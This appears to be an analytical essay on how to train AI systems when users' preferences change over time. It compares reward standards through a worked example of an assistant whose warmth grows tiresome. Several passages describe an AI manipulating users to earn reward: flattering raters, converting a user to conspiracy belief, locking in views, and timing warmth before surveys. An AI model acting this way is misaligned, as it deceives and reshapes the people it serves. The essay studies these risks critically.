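A hypothetical user likes an assistant's warmth at first but later finds it grating. She values a plain answer at 1 every week. She values a warm answer at 1.5 in the first week, and each week of warm answers lowers that value by 0.2, so after eight such weeks she would rather have no answer than another warm one. Weeks of plain answers do not restore her taste for warmth. These numbers are invented, and the decline is steeper than in the month-long British trial.

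Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a way to compare standards in such cases. They let the reward depend on the person's state of mind, θ, as well as on what the AI does. A plan for ten weeks then has the score

score = R(week 1, θ) + R(week 2, θ) + … + R(week 10, θ)

and the developer has to decide whose θ to use.

| Judgement that counts | Name in Carroll and colleagues | Best plan for ten weeks |
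|---|---|---|
| Her first | Initial reward | Warm every week |
| Her latest | Final reward | Warm for one week |
| Each week's own, averaged | Real-time reward | Warm for three weeks, then plain |
| The one she endorses on reflection | Privileged reward | Depends on what she endorses |

Going by the rater's first judgement means choosing ten warm weeks, which are worth 15 by that judgement but only 6 by the sum of what she feels in each week. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition pushes him into a life that he then hates, and keeps pushing. They also warn of lock-in, where an AI holds people to views they would otherwise have outgrown. Using the first judgement looks safe because the assistant has not yet had a chance to change her, but the best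 defence of it is that occasional users may never get past the first stage.

One option is to count the rater's latest judgement, since by the end she has more experience and often more information. Gebreegziabher and colleagues suggest that immediate ratings reflect fluency and coherence, which are easy to notice at once, while later ones reflect whether the answer was useful. But the assistant's own style helps to shape her later judgement. After ten weeks of warm answers, she wishes they had been plain, but after ten weeks of plain answers, she would still value a warm answer at 1.5 and wish for that. The assistant could therefore alternate between the two styles if a developer retrained it every ten weeks on its users' latest views. Giving more weight to recent labels, as NS-DPO does, would not prevent this.

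Carroll and colleagues call this standard a "carte blanche" for influence, because an AI can score well by changing the user before she judges it. They place ordinary RLHF close to it, since raters judge an answer after reading it and can be swayed by flattery or miss faults that the AI has hidden. A defender can reply that this objection applies to manipulation, not hindsight. If the user changed her view because she learned that the letter needed a deadline, she would have little reason to go back to her earlier one.

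**An average over the period of use** counts the user's judgement in every week rather than at a single time. It also favours the sensible plan of three warm weeks followed by plain ones. But if the assistant has to keep one style throughout, the better style depends on the length of the period. The warm style scores higher than the plain one over five weeks, the same over six and lower over seven, so a developer who runs a one-month trial will choose differently from one who runs a three-month trial.

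The average also rewards an AI for making people easier to please. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one −100. Seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each further one +100. Over three or more steps, converting him gives the highest total. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible states. If an AI can permanently move someone into a state where it can earn a higher average reward, every optimal plan over a long enough period does so.

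Shorter planning periods can remove this incentive, since an AI that considers only the next answer gains nothing from Bob's later enthusiasm. But they can also encourage clickbait, which attracts users immediately but loses their trust later, because only a system that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. Training on single answers, as in ordinary RLHF, is less likely to produce slow campaigns like Bob's conversion than training on months of interaction.

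One option is to count the judgement the rater endorses on reflection. She might decide that she wants warmth when she is upset and plain answers otherwise, which none of her ratings would have revealed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes momentary wants from goals, long-term commitments and values, which can all conflict at once. Her irritation with a warm opening reflects a momentary want, and she may still endorse a warm assistant because she is trying to write kinder letters.

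Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, collected such judgements by having a language model discuss examples of an AI agent's behaviour with each of 30 participants. The model guessed which features they cared about, suggested others, and asked for their response. In one study, participants judged whether an agent picking apples among its neighbours' orchards was respectful. A second language model then used the conversation to predict each person's judgements, and was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue.

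This shows that reflection makes people easier to predict, but not that it makes their judgements better. Participants labelled the test examples only after the dialogue, so those labels could not be compared with judgements made before reflection. The language model's suggestions may also have shaped what participants came to care about. Kanwal and Tran point out more generally that asking people for their preferences helps to form them. A developer can reduce this risk by having someone other than the assistant under evaluation lead the discussion, and by including people who have used both styles for some time.

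Carroll and colleagues rightly object that choosing a privileged judgement requires a decision about values, but so does choosing the first judgement, the latest or the average. Reflection at least lets the user take part in that decision.

### Changes that both views approve

Another approach is to act only where the earlier and later views agree. In *The Concept of Development*, the economist Sen (1988) considered the same problem for whole societies, where economic development changes the values people use to judge it. He proposed counting a change as an improvement if it is better by both the old values and the new ones. Adding a deadline to the boiler letter probably passes this test, since the rater would have welcomed it in January if someone had explained why it mattered. Replacing warm answers with plain ones fails because the user's first and last judgements disagree.

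Carroll and colleagues propose a related rule under which a plan is acceptable only if, in every state the person could reach, they would rate it at least as highly as inaction by the AI. If having no assistant is worth 0, plans with zero to six warm weeks pass in the ten-week example. A plan with seven fails because the user, when most tired of warmth, would score it at −0.5, valuing each warm week at −0.5 and each of the three plain weeks at 1. The rule excludes the worst plans but doesn't choose among the rest. In harder cases it may allow only inaction, as it does with Bob.

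They also consider judging by the views a person would have had without the AI. This fails for the warm assistant because a user who never met it would never have tired of warmth, so by this rule the assistant should be warm for ten weeks. Forbidding the AI to change the user's views at all would allow no warmth.

### Pleasure as felt and as remembered

Memory can also make an average of weekly ratings differ from a single rating at the end. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish experienced utility, the pleasure or pain people feel at the time, from remembered utility, how good or bad the episode seems afterwards. In one experiment they describe, 32 people held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial included all the pain of the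 shorter one and more, yet 69% chose to repeat the longer one.

Such choices fit the peak–end rule, by which people remember an episode as roughly the average of its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. If the rule applied to the warm assistant, the most fondly remembered plan would be nine plain weeks followed by one warm week, with a peak and an end of 1.5. Three warm weeks followed by plain ones would give more pleasure in total (10.9 against 10.5), but she would remember them less fondly. A developer who trained on end-of-quarter surveys could therefore reward an assistant for holding back its warmth until just before the survey. The experiments covered episodes lasting seconds or minutes, so the rule may not hold over ten weeks.

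Kahneman and colleagues argue that the correct total sums the pleasure of every moment, weighting early and late moments equally. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, questions both the equal weighting and the assumption that the value of one period does not depend on the others. A user might reasonably prefer an assistant that gets better to one that gets worse, even if the weekly pleasures add up to the same total. Kahneman and colleagues can reply that if the decline bothers her, it already lowers the pleasure she feels each week.

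Scale recalibration is a more basic problem, because summing ratings assumes that people use the scale in the same way throughout. Kahneman and colleagues suggest a partial remedy, which is to treat the neutral feeling as a fixed zero. The temperature that feels neither hot nor cold can change, but the neutral feeling is still easy to recognise. A developer could therefore ask whether each conversation was pleasant, unpleasant or neither, and so detect when the assistant's warmth starts to annoy the user, even if the user's numerical ratings have shifted.

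### Learning to accept less

People can also adapt to something bad. In La Fontaine's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are unripe. The philosopher Jon Elster asks in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, why a just society should satisfy people's wants if people have stopped wanting what they cannot have. By his own account, the fox loses nothing when he is denied the grapes, but only because he already believed he could not have them. Elster argues that people who adapted without limit would be satisfied whatever anyone did, so their satisfaction could not guide a choice.

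Sen has a similar worry about poverty. Ingrid Robeyns quotes him in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* as writing that a hungry, homeless person can still score high on happiness after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". The same could happen with an assistant, though the stakes are usually much lower. A user whose assistant often gets dates wrong may learn to check them herself, stop minding, and rate it 5 out of 5. A developer who trusted her latest judgement, or changed her January complaints to match it, would mistake her resignation for an improvement in the assistant.

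The best reply is that much adaptation is reasonable. Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational, and that their rationality depends on how the person herself appraises them. Robeyns also warns against finding adaptation where there is none, since an outsider may overlook someone's deliberate trade-off. For example, the user may know about the wrong dates and keep the assistant because it is free.

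If, as in the fable, her contentment depends on believing that nothing better is available, it should weaken when she can get something better. The developer could test this by giving some long-term users a more accurate assistant for a month at the same price, then letting them choose between the two. If they keep the new one and now complain about wrong dates in the old one, their earlier satisfaction was a poor guide. If they go back, he has less reason to overrule them.

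### When the task fixes the standard

Some judgements can be checked against a standard outside the rater. If a written policy says that an answer must not reveal a private person's home address, an answer that does so breaks the policy in both January and June, however many such answers the rater has seen. If she flags the same answers more or less often in June, she was wrong in at least one of those months. The developer should correct both months' labels towards the policy, using examples labelled by the people who wrote it, because January's labels may already have been too lenient. The policy acts as what Carroll and colleagues call a privileged reward.

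A policy can be wrong or incomplete, and raters who have read thousands of answers may be the first to notice a harm it misses. But if they start applying a better rule without telling the developer, the labels will mix two policies. They should report the gap so that the developer can revise the policy, record the date of the change and have raters relabel the affected answers.

When the goal is for users to enjoy an assistant, no one can use a document to show that a user is wrong to be bored. Kahneman and colleagues limit their theory to cases where a "separate value judgment" has already made experience the relevant criterion, and this is such a case. The user's later ratings are evidence about what she should get next, but weaker evidence about what a newcomer should get. The developer should therefore train for each stage of use separately or offer a warmth setting that users can change.

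Many outputs involve both kinds of standard. The rater who lowered the boiler letter from 6 to 4 may have taken off one point for the missing deadline and one because she was tired of warm openings. If the developer asked about the two separately, they could apply the first deduction for every user and the second only for people who have read as many warm openings as she has.
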